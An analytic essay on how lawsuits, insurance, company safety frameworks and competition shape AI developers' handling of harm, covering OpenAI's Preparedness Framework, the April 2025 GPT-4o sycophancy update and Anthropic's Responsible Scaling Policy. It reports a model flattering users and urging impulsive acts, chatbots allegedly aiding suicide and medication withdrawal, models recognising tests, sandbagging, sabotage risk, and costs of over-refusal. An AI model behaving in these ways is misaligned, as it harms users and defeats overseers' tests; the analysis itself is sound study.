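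State governments can also sue over harms that are too small or scattered for individuals to pursue. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. According to Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026), in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, they accuse the company of advertising ChatGPT as safe even though its design put children and other vulnerable people in serious danger. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that many of the claims resemble those that states had recently settled with Meta. That approach won $942 million from Meta, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

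OpenAI has changed its products during this period. After the Raines sued, it stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with under-18s, although Thubron reports that it relaxed some mental health restrictions a month later. In February 2026 it removed GPT-4o from its consumer app. Critics had found the model too agreeable, and it features in several of the lawsuits. In August it launched ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger safeguards and parental controls.

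These changes are what one would expect from a company responding to a possible cost, and OpenAI made the earliest of them within about three months of the Raine lawsuit, well before a trial. But the deaths also brought bad publicity, and OpenAI's staff presumably wanted to prevent more of them, so the effect of the lawsuits is hard to isolate. The changes may also have been inadequate. Mathias Habib, who was 15, died by suicide in April 2026. According to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), his parents allege that 23 days earlier he had asked ChatGPT about ending his life, and that nobody alerted them.

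Another case raises the question of whether OpenAI took more care to prevent harms to people who were likely to sue. Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy, died in February 2026, and her parents allege that ChatGPT planned her withdrawal from her medication. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, their lawyers point out that OpenAI's published rules for its models did not let users override the ban on reproducing copyrighted text, but gave less authority to the guidance against regulated medical advice. Copyright owners are often large companies that can detect copying and afford lawyers, so fear of lawsuits could explain the difference. A simpler explanation is that a ban on copying is easier to define than a ban on medical advice, much of which is useful.

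### Reputation, customers and staff

The invented example counts only what a court could take, but a company can lose more than that. Trout objects that the standard model of judgment-proofness leaves out future profits and everything managers value besides money. In March 2025 investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion. If a catastrophe would wipe out a company worth that much, a 0.1% chance of it costs the owners $300 million in expectation, even if no court holds the company liable. That is well above the $80 million for the chatbot harm, which reverses the order of the two harms in the example. It is still only 6% of the $5 billion expected harm to society, because the owners can't lose more than the whole company.

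Customers also put pressure on a company, mainly over faults they can see. A developer whose models stopped presenting false claims as fact would win business from competitors, so it has a good commercial reason to fund research on that problem. It has much less to show buyers when it prevents a rare attack, and the victims of such an attack may not be customers.

Reputation can make companies care about accidents elsewhere in their industry. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the public and regulators turned against the whole American industry, and plant operators set up a body to inspect one another. AI companies have a similar interest in each other's safety. But a careless company keeps all the money it saves by neglecting safety, while its competitors share the damage to the industry's reputation. Trout therefore expects companies to take too little care,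 even with a shared reputation at risk, unless they find a way to police one another.

Companies also need to recruit and keep skilled staff. California law does not let employers enforce agreements that stop people from joining a competitor, so unhappy researchers can leave easily. In November 2023 more than 700 OpenAI employees threatened to quit unless the board that had tried to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, resigned. They had power over the company, but the episode doesn't show that they would use it to stop a dangerous release.

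These pressures give companies reasons to care about catastrophes. But for a startup that is losing money, falling behind competitors may be a more pressing threat to its survival than a disaster that will probably never happen.

### Punitive damages for near misses

One way to make a company pay for a catastrophe that would bankrupt it is to charge it beforehand. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that courts award punitive damages, a sum on top of compensation, when an AI system does limited harm in a way that could have been catastrophic. The company would then pay for the risk it took as well as the harm it did. Some actual harm is necessary, because normally nobody can sue over a near miss that hurts no one.

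Suppose the company in the invented example also has a 1% chance of such a near miss. Punitive damages of $6 billion would add $60 million to its expected cost from the attack, for a total of $85 million, slightly more than the cost of the chatbot harm. To make the company bear the full $5 billion, the court would have to award almost $500 billion, ten times what the company can pay. If the chance of a near miss were 10%, an award of just under $50 billion would be enough. The proposal therefore works best for catastrophes that have many smaller failures as warnings.

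The court would also have to estimate the probability and size of a disaster that didn't happen. If experts' estimates differed by a factor of ten, so would the damages. American courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. If the near miss did $100 million of damage, a punitive award of nine times that would add only $9 million to the company's expected cost. Large awards would also give companies a strong reason to hide their near misses.

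### Strict liability

In a negligence case, the victim has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful.

How much difference this makes depends on how courts judge reasonable care. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that an American company cannot excuse itself just by following its industry's usual practice. They cite a 1932 case in which a tugboat's owner was at fault for not having a working radio receiver, even though most tugboats had none, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo lost. Trout thinks that courts in practice mostly compare a company with the best practice in its industry. If he is right, courts will rarely fault an AI developer for omitting a precaution that no other developer takes, whereas strict liability would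 make it pay for the resulting harm anyway.

It would not solve the other problems. In the invented example, making liability certain raises the expected cost of the attack from $25 million to $50 million, which is still below $80 million. Victims also have to prove that the AI system caused the harm. California law bars a company from arguing in its defence that its AI acted autonomously. CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court claiming chatbot gave advice* (2026) describes a case in which the parents of a man who died of an overdose rely on that law, but they still have to show that the chatbot's advice led to his death.

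After an attack, a developer could also blame the attacker. Nuclear operators remain liable for harm that others cause if the operators' security was inadequate, and Kierans and colleagues would hold AI companies responsible similarly. The objection is that developers would then pay for harms that users could prevent more cheaply, and might withdraw useful products to avoid the risk. Trout sees a growing consensus that developers are best placed to reduce the losses, but he assumes that they are and doesn't argue for it.

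### Compulsory insurance

Insurance turns a possible future loss into a regular payment, the premium. If the insurer charges careful companies less, they have a reason to be careful now. But insurance can also make companies less careful, because the insurer will pay for an accident, a problem economists call moral hazard.

Companies are unlikely to buy cover for catastrophes voluntarily, and few insurers want to sell it. As Tran notes, insurers do best with harms that have identifiable victims and losses they can count, and some insurers are already testing policies for chatbot errors. Existing policies almost always exclude nuclear harm, war-like acts and failures of critical infrastructure.

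Trout reviewed the evidence on when insurers make their customers safer. He works for a company that sells AI insurance, though he says it did not fund the research. His findings suggest the following pattern.

| | Insurers more likely to reduce risk | Insurers less likely to reduce risk |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | A few large companies | Many small ones |
| Policies | Large, above about $100 million | Small |
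| Insurer | Owned by its customers, or specialised in their industry | A subsidiary of the company it insures |
| Insurance market | Concentrated, so the insurer keeps the benefit of its safety work | Competitive, so rivals share the benefit or charge too little |
| Liability | Clear and strict | Dependent on proving fault |
| Harm | Accidents that soon come to light | Deliberate misuse, or harm that appears decades later |

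American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and bases its premiums partly on what it finds. In cyber insurance, by contrast, some insurers have reduced their costs by hiring lawyers who hid damaging information about the insurers' customers, which lowers the chance of losing a lawsuit but doesn't make anyone safer.

Trout proposes compulsory insurance for only the few most advanced AI developers. Each would need at least about $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes, including those involving biological weapons, and could not use an insurer it owned. This would meet several of the conditions in the table, but a biological attack is deliberate misuse, which insurers find particularly hard to prevent.

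Premiums alone might have little effect on a company's behaviour. In the invented example, the attack has a 0.1% probability and the company has a 50% chance of being liable if it happens, so an insurer would expect to pay out $1 million on a $2 billion policy. A premium close to that would hardly change what the company does. Trout expects insurers to charge more than 10% of the cover for a risk this unfamiliar, which would be over $200 million a year. But a high premium encourages safety only if the insurer can tell which companies are safer and charge them less. Inspections and conditions of cover might therefore matter more than the premium.

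Insurers would have no record of past AI catastrophes to use when assessing those companies. They have managed fairly well without such a record for nuclear power, but the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the business closures of the COVID-19 pandemic caught them unprepared. Trout replies that neither governments nor markets foresaw those events either. He accepts that nobody can sell insurance against human extinction, but hopes that precautions against smaller catastrophes would also make extinction less likely.

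Governments can make insurance easier to provide by capping liability. The United States did this for nuclear accidents in 1957, setting the cap at the most insurance the industry could get. Kierans and colleagues say that this ensures quick compensation but does nothing to limit the damage an accident can do. Trout also favours limited liability for AI catastrophes, combined with strict liability. In the invented example, a cap of $2 billion would reduce the company's expected cost from the attack from $25 million to $2 million, even if courts were certain to hold it liable.

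## What company tests detect and what they miss

A company can delay a release over a harm only if its staff learn of the harm before the release. Fear of lawsuits may make them look harder, but what they find depends on their tests. The company's rules for acting on test results then determine its response. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out OpenAI's rules for the most severe risks.

### From tests to approval

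OpenAI first chooses which types of harm to test for and treat as possible grounds for holding up a release. It calls these tracked categories. The three categories are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, in which AI speeds up AI research and people may lose the ability to oversee it. For each category, OpenAI describes how a model could lead to severe harm and sets two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". In biology, a model reaches High if it gives someone with basic technical training meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021 did. It reaches Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or do all the engineering for a biological threat without human help.

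OpenAI then runs automated tests. A score above a level OpenAI chose in advance suggests that the model may have crossed a threshold. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, because an attacker may find a way around the refusals. They may follow up with laboratory studies or trials by outside experts. OpenAI treats the results of even a thorough test as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because users may later find better ways to draw them out.

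A model may also recognise that it is in a test and behave differently. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* reports that OpenAI acknowledged this problem in late 2026, along with the more basic problem that repeated tests cover only the risks the company already knows about. OpenAI now also uses AI agents to look for unfamiliar failures, but the results don't show how often those failures happen in ordinary use. It has also brought in four outside firms. One of them, Transluce, will look for gaps in OpenAI's tests of whether its models behave as intended, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

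The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reviews the results and recommends what to do. A model at the High threshold needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release, and a model at the Critical threshold needs them during development as well. The chief executive, or someone he appoints, makes the final decision, though a board committee can review it and the board can reverse it. The word "sufficiently" leaves a lot to their judgement, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the April 2025 version, objects that OpenAI never says how confident it must be that the safeguards work.

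Still, crossing a threshold can have consequences. In August 2026 OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model in development, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that many Astra training and testing jobs would stay paused until they met stricter security requirements. Some of the wider slowdown that summer followed a security incident at the company, so the threshold was not the only cause. By 1 September, when *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model was at the Critical level, OpenAI was preparing to release it with stronger safeguards.

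### Which harms qualify

A harm must meet five criteria to become a tracked category. The table applies them to three harms from the first section. OpenAI has published its decision on only the first harm, so the entries for the other two are rough guesses.

| Criterion | Help with a biological attack | Chatbot worsens users' illnesses | Job loss from automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible: AI could lead to severe harm by a route that someone can identify | Yes | Yes | Yes |
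| Measurable: tests of the model closely track the potential for harm | Fairly well, though knowledge alone does not make a weapon | Poorly, because harm may build up over long conversations | Poorly, because much depends on employers |
| Severe: thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Yes | Only if separate cases count together | Yes, in money |
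| Net new: impossible at that scale, at that cost or for that attacker with the tools of 2021 | Yes, if the model lets novices do it | Possibly | Possibly |
| Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly remedy it | Yes | Each death is, but the company can correct the chatbot after early cases | Probably not, because it takes years |

These criteria favour sudden catastrophes over slow or scattered harms, whether local or global. OpenAI says it set a high bar for severity so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that it handles lesser harms through other policies. That is a reasonable way to stop frequent small problems from taking up everyone's time. The last criterion also makes sense if the company notices slower harms after release and is able and willing to correct them.

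OpenAI does not specify the period for counting victims under its severity criterion, or whether the thousands must come from one event. The billion-user chatbot in the first section, which seriously harms a thousand people a year, would reach "thousands" within a few years if OpenAI added the cases together, but never if it judged each case separately.

OpenAI tracked persuasion as a risk category in its safety framework until April 2025. It removed the category because persuasion did not fit its criteria and because it thought many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that OpenAI's recent models had already reached "medium" risk for persuasion. OpenAI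 dropped the "low" and "medium" levels at the same time because they had played no practical part in its decisions. The removal therefore probably didn't lead to the release of any model OpenAI was holding back, but a higher persuasion score in future would not trigger the framework's safeguards.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objects that OpenAI's 2025 framework applies only to specific dangers that someone has already named and can measure. The first version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, included a separate effort to find "unknown unknowns". The 2025 version lists "research categories" for risks that OpenAI cannot yet measure well or that could weaken its safeguards, such as models that deliberately underperform in tests. OpenAI studies these categories further, and some can add to the safeguards that a model needs once it has crossed a threshold for another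 risk. They can't normally delay a release on their own.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework appears to have remained in force through 2026. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise the framework. A month later, it said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was working on rules that would require structured safety documentation before training could continue. Neither announcement changed the five criteria.

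OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how the company meets Californian and European legal requirements, although OpenAI (2026) calls the older framework "the foundation" of its approach. The new document covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. This threshold is far lower than the older framework's, but users' deaths in separate incidents would not be added together to meet it. The document also brings back part of the persuasion category as "harmful manipulation", which includes election interference and other influence campaigns. However, OpenAI has set no levels of danger for this category and expects to rely on monitoring after release. A manipulative model could therefore cause concern without producing any test result that would stop its launch.

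### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, ten days after publishing the new framework, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The update made the chatbot more sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) described a model that flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company acknowledged that such behaviour could endanger users' mental health.

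The update had generally done well in OpenAI's automated tests of skills and personality. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of people using the old one. The users seemed to like the new version. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and researchers at the company were studying emotional reliance on chatbots.

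The company therefore had to choose between encouraging test results and the experts' vague unease. It released the update, and later described this as "the wrong call". Willison (2025), an independent software developer, thought the biggest mistake was to trust the automated tests and user trials over the experts. The experts' unease had no score and no agreed threshold for blocking a launch. OpenAI used even its tests for deception and false claims mainly to track progress.

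In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI first attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback. Developers train a chatbot partly by scoring its answers and making high-scoring answers more likely. In its second account, OpenAI said the update had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the influence of the main score, which had kept sycophancy in check.

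An invented example shows how that could happen. Suppose a user announces a reckless plan. An honest answer gets 9 out of 10 on the main score and 4 for user approval, while a flattering answer gets 6 and 9. If the main score counts for 90% of the total, the honest answer wins 8.5 to 6.3. If the two scores count equally, the flattering answer wins 7.5 to 6.5, and training will make flattery more common.

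The A/B test was a poor check on this problem because it also measured whether users liked the answers. Users may press thumbs-up on flattery that is harming them. A small trial can also miss a rare harm. Suppose an update seriously harms one user in 100,000 in its first week. It has a 61% chance of harming nobody in a trial with 50,000 users. But according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The same update would harm 5,000 of them.

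OpenAI withdrew the update quickly. By Sunday 27 April it could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI then promised to treat behaviour such as deception and unreliability as a reason to block a launch, even when the evidence was hard to quantify and users liked the model. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers and, in some cases, run an early trial with volunteers. These changes address the faults that OpenAI identified, but they set no threshold for blocking a launch, so outsiders can't easily check whether the company is keeping its promise.

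OpenAI's Model Spec, its public guide to how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy before the update, but this had not been enough. In October 2026 the company reorganised the guide around five values, including honesty and care. It acknowledged that its current models did not fully reflect them, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

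The amount of testing also depended on how important OpenAI thought a release was. OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* reports that more than 100 outside testers had access to versions of GPT-4o over several months before it first launched in 2024. OpenAI expected the April 2025 update to be fairly subtle and did not announce it in advance.

The Preparedness Framework was unlikely to catch this failure. It applies to updates that could plausibly cross one of its thresholds, and a more agreeable personality does not make a model better at designing weapons. OpenAI's other safety tests did cover questions about suicide and health, but the tests that could block a launch focused on malicious users. OpenAI could have kept the framework and added a sycophancy test, as it later did, and the update's popularity gave it a commercial reason to go ahead. The gap in testing therefore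 does not prove that OpenAI missed the problem because it was preoccupied with catastrophe.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, that was about 1.2 million people a week whom such a mistake could affect. The estimate does not show how many of them were worse off for using ChatGPT, and some may have been better off. But if a bad update led to death or grave injury for even one in a thousand of them, it would harm 1,200 people in a week. Within two weeks the total would be in the thousands, which is the number in OpenAI's own definition of severe harm.

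### Legible and illegible problems

OpenAI's testers sensed that something was wrong with GPT-4o, but some global risks may be much harder to see. In November 2025 Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long written about AI risk, argued that this could make some safety work counterproductive. He distinguished legible problems, which company leaders and officials can readily see and understand, from illegible ones, which are obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot. He assumed that leaders are unlikely to release an AI system while a legible problem remains unsolved, but may well release it with an illegible one. On that assumption, he argued, solving the legible problems sooner brings the release forward and leaves less time to solve the illegible ones.

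Suppose leaders will release a very powerful system as soon as researchers can stop it from helping with cyberattacks, which will take ten years. The system also has an obscure, or "illegible", flaw in its goals that will take twelve years to fix, so people will use the flawed system for two years. If extra funding solves the cyberattack problem in six years, people will use the flawed system for six years. If researchers instead make the flaw obvious to the leaders, the leaders will delay the release until year twelve. Dai therefore thinks that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

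Dai's conclusion depends heavily on whether leaders would wait. Let *q* be the probability that they would, *L* the expected harm from a release with the legible problem unsolved, and *D* the extra expected harm from having less time to solve the illegible one. Solving the legible problem prevents (1 − *q*)*L* of harm on average and adds *qD*, so it does more good than harm if *q* is below *L*/(*L* + *D*). If the two harms are equal, this means leaders must be less than 50% likely to wait. If *D* is nine times *L*, the threshold falls to 10%. Dai is concerned with threats to human survival, where *D* could be very large, so his conclusion might hold even if leaders would usually go ahead.

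Several of his critics think *q* is close to zero. They argue that competitive pressure would lead companies to release a system even after a clear demonstration that it had a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. Governments can be tolerant too. In July 2025, about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok had called itself "MechaHitler", the US Department of Defense announced a contract with the company worth up to $200 million. The Astra case suggests something in between. OpenAI delayed parts of its work on the model because of a danger that was easy to recognise, then released it with safeguards. It also shelved a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. Companies do sometimes wait, but a delay of a few weeks would give researchers little time to find an obscure flaw.

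Others reply that researchers may have to solve legible problems before they can make progress on illegible ones. Dai attributes a version of this argument to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. For example, training today's models on human ratings might teach researchers lessons they will need for controlling systems too capable for people to judge. Dai accepts this is possible, but asks whether there are even less legible problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on.

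A more general objection is that people should be suspicious when someone argues against doing something good on the grounds that others might respond badly. Dai answers that the same principle would excuse building more powerful AI, since its builders can claim that a capable, safe system is good and trust others to make it safe.

One researcher who was wary of Dai's reasoning worried about legible work for a different reason, which does not depend on how leaders respond. He thought that solving legible problems can make illegible ones worse. His main example was training on human ratings, where a model that learns to win approval may learn to hide its faults as well as correct them. The GPT-4o update was a mild case of behaviour that won approval without being good.

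This is hard to test because illegible problems are, by definition, hard to point to. Several readers asked Dai for examples, and he later published a list of problems he had tried to make more legible. Another commenter suggested gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence as AI takes over more economic and political roles. That would be a global risk, but testing a single model would probably reveal little about it, and it would not happen suddenly. It would therefore be hard to fit within OpenAI's criteria for a tracked category, however much harm it might do.

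### The cost of blocking too much

Safeguards against easily recognised catastrophes also have drawbacks, and most of the people affected would never have caused such a catastrophe. The safeguards use computing power. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it introduced in 2026 for its most capable models uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. Safeguards can also hinder legitimate users, because a question about how a virus spreads, or why a laboratory procedure failed, could come from a vaccine researcher or from someone building a weapon. A filter may block the researcher, which is a false refusal, or fail to stop the attacker.

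Attackers are so rare that even an accurate filter will mostly block innocent people. In an invented example, a chatbot has ten million conversations about biology each week, 100 of them with people who want to build a weapon.

| Filter | Malicious conversations it blocks, out of 100 | Legitimate conversations it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Loose: catches 80% of misuse and blocks 0.1% of legitimate use | 80 | 10,000 |
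| Medium: catches 95% and blocks 1% | 95 | 100,000 |
| Strict: catches 99% and blocks 5% | 99 | 500,000 |
| Loose for verified researchers, strict for everyone else | 98 | 59,000 |

Moving from the medium filter to the strict one stops four more malicious conversations and blocks 400,000 more legitimate ones. This is worthwhile only if stopping those four prevents more harm than the extra 400,000 blocks cause. The company should block a conversation when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, where *p* is the probability that the conversation is malicious, *H* is the expected harm that blocking a malicious one prevents, and *C* is the harm that blocking a legitimate one causes.

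Suppose a false refusal costs $100 in lost time, and an attack would do $1 trillion of damage. If blocking one malicious conversation lowers the chance of an attack by one in 100,000, it prevents $10 million of expected harm. The company should block any conversation with more than about a one in 100,000 chance of being malicious, which is the average for all ten million conversations. If blocking lowers the chance of an attack by only one in ten million, perhaps because the attacker would probably fail anyway or could use another company's model, the cut-off rises to about one in 1,000, and most researchers get their answers. Nobody knows which figure is closer. The $100 is uncertain too, because a false refusal that delays a vaccine could lead to deaths.

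The last row of the table shows a way to ease the trade-off. It assumes that nine million of the legitimate conversations, but only five of the malicious ones, involve researchers whose identity the company has checked. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework includes a similar option called "trust-based access". Such checks could exclude students, independent scientists and small laboratories that can't easily prove who they are. They also do little to stop an attacker who works at a respected institution.

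Companies are much more likely to learn that a filter has blocked a legitimate request than that it has let a dangerous one through. Researchers complain about false refusals and may switch to a competitor, while someone who gets help with a weapon has good reason not to report it. A company that adjusts its filters in response to user feedback will therefore tend to loosen them, even if the stricter setting prevents more harm.

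## How competition changes the reasoning

A strict filter prevents less harm if an attacker can get the same help from another company's chatbot. Executives apply similar reasoning to bigger decisions, such as whether to release a model or build it at all. Some accept that AI could cause a catastrophe, but argue that if their company stopped, others would continue.

### The argument for carrying on

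The argument has five premises.

1. The chance of a catastrophe depends on all developers together, so total risk is what matters.
2. If this company stops, its rivals will carry on.
3. The rivals' systems could cause the same catastrophe, so stopping would hardly lower the total risk.
4. The rivals are less careful, and this company can influence them only while it is among the leaders.
5. A company should do whatever makes the total risk lowest.

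It follows that the company should carry on. People usually quote the second premise, which is probably true but proves little on its own. Suppose five developers each add an independent 2% chance of catastrophe. The total risk is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. If one company withdraws and the others carry on as before, the total falls to 7.8%, so that company was adding 1.8 percentage points, nearly a fifth of the risk. To cancel out that reduction, the other four would each have to raise their risk from 2% to about 2.5%.

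The answer changes if the risks combine differently. In every row below except the first, four careful developers each have a 2% risk and one reckless developer has a 10% risk. One of the careful developers then withdraws.

| How the risks combine | Total risk with all five | Total risk after the withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| All five have independent risks of 2% | 9.6% | 7.8% |
| The most reckless developer sets the risk | 10% | 10% |
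| The most reckless developer sets the risk, and the withdrawal brings it customers and staff that raise its risk to 12% | 10% | 12% |
| The first to finish sets the risk, and all are equally likely to be first | 3.6% | 4.0% |
| The first to finish sets the risk, but a calmer race lets the others cut their risks to 1.5% and 9% | 3.6% | 3.4% |

If attackers choose the model with the weakest safeguards, the most reckless developer might determine the risk of a biological attack. If the first developer to finish determines the risk, a careful developer makes matters worse by withdrawing, because the reckless developer's chance of being first rises from one in five to one in four. But a small improvement in the other developers' behaviour is enough to reverse that result. Nobody knows which row is closest to the real industry, and different harms may fit different rows.

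The fourth premise is also easy to believe for the wrong reasons, since every developer can think of itself as the careful one. Some people reject the fifth premise, and might say that a company shouldn't impose a risk of death on strangers even if someone else would impose it anyway.

This reasoning affects global risks more than local ones. If a company withdraws its chatbot, a user may well switch to a rival's and come to the same harm. But if the company's chatbot made a patient's illness worse, a court would hardly accept the excuse that another chatbot would have done the same.

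### A model of a race

In 2013 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a mathematical model of several teams racing to develop a very powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. A disaster is equally bad for everyone. The model also includes "enmity", which is how much a team minds losing to a rival whose AI turns out to be safe, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

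Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the second team can win only by choosing a level below *s* − Δ. Winning is then worth almost *s* − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is enmity. The second team will overtake if *s* is greater than Δ/*e*. The leader therefore chooses the highest safety level at which it still wins, which is Δ/*e* or 1, whichever is lower, so the winner is less safe when its lead is narrow or enmity is strong.

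The table gives the chance of disaster when capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1.

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 50% | 80% |
| Everybody's capability | 67% | 83% |

The danger rises with the number of competing teams. It also rises when teams know more about each other's progress, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut its precautions. Less enmity between teams makes disaster much less likely. With two well-informed teams, halving enmity lowers the chance of disaster from 67% to 42%.

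In this model, when one of five well-informed teams withdraws, the chance of disaster falls from 83% to 80%, because the leader is then further ahead on average. The argument for staying in the race assumes that the company withdrawing is more careful than the others, but the teams in this model are all equally willing to cut corners.

The percentages aren't forecasts. The model has a single race with one winner, and the teams can't make agreements or learn from accidents and don't face lawsuits. Real companies release new AI systems every few months and can fix some of their mistakes. The model would fit better if AI began to speed up AI research so much that competitors couldn't catch the first company to reach that point.

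### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, relied on a similar argument when it rewrote its frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026. The company had published the first version in September 2023. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, it was the first framework of its kind, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones.

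Early versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy matched each level of capability with the safeguards it would require. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless the company's safeguards kept the risk acceptable. This implied that Anthropic would pause if the safeguards weren't ready.

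Anthropic's promise to pause had an escape clause in a footnote. In 2023 the clause covered only an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Under the much broader 2024 version, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then put serious effort into persuading the US government to act. The promise had therefore always depended on rivals to some extent, but Williams and Freund note that many people thought it was binding and that Anthropic didn't correct them.

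Version 3.0 dropped the promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, also argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic accepts that this has not happened yet, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

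The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| Danger threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| AI significantly helps people with basic training to make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep protections at least as strong as today's, including filters and security controls | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
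| AI replaces the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend those protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on detecting the threat | Make the same argument for well-funded groups, probably with much stronger security |
| AI with wide access to sensitive systems could sabotage them | Publish details of the models' abilities and behaviour, the monitoring and the risk | Make a strong argument that the AI will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
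| AI automates or dramatically speeds up AI research | Pursue ambitious security research, log all critical development work and test the models' behaviour | Make a strong argument that covers attackers backed by leading states, the company's own staff and the AI itself |

Anthropic expects to meet the industry recommendations in the first and third rows but does not guarantee it. The gap is widest in the other two rows, where the recommendations probably require stronger security, meant to stop even a hostile state from stealing a model. Anthropic had previously presented that security as its own commitment.

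The policy still requires a delay in two situations, both involving a model that has reached the last threshold. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will wait until its own protections are as good as theirs. Neither requirement applies when the race is close and some rivals are careless. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in such cases, but does not promise one.

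### Risk Reports and later revisions

In place of the old promise, Anthropic has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all the company's public models, and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those it has already reported on. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and lists ways it could be wrong. For example, the models might recognise tests more often than it believes.

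These reports must cover both total and marginal risk. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when its models pose a significant risk, even if they add little to the risk from other companies' models. If it finds that the industry's total risk is high and cites its own small marginal risk as part of its reason for continuing, it must also explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees, must approve the report along with the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy.

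Anthropic also publishes safety goals for itself in a Frontier Safety Roadmap. One was to become as good at finding ways around its own chemical and biological weapons filters as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it met this goal in October 2026, about three months early. That is encouraging, although the company both set the goal and judged the result.

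Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July 2026. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, and it let the trustees request outside reviews of Risk Reports. In May it revised the threshold for new weapons.

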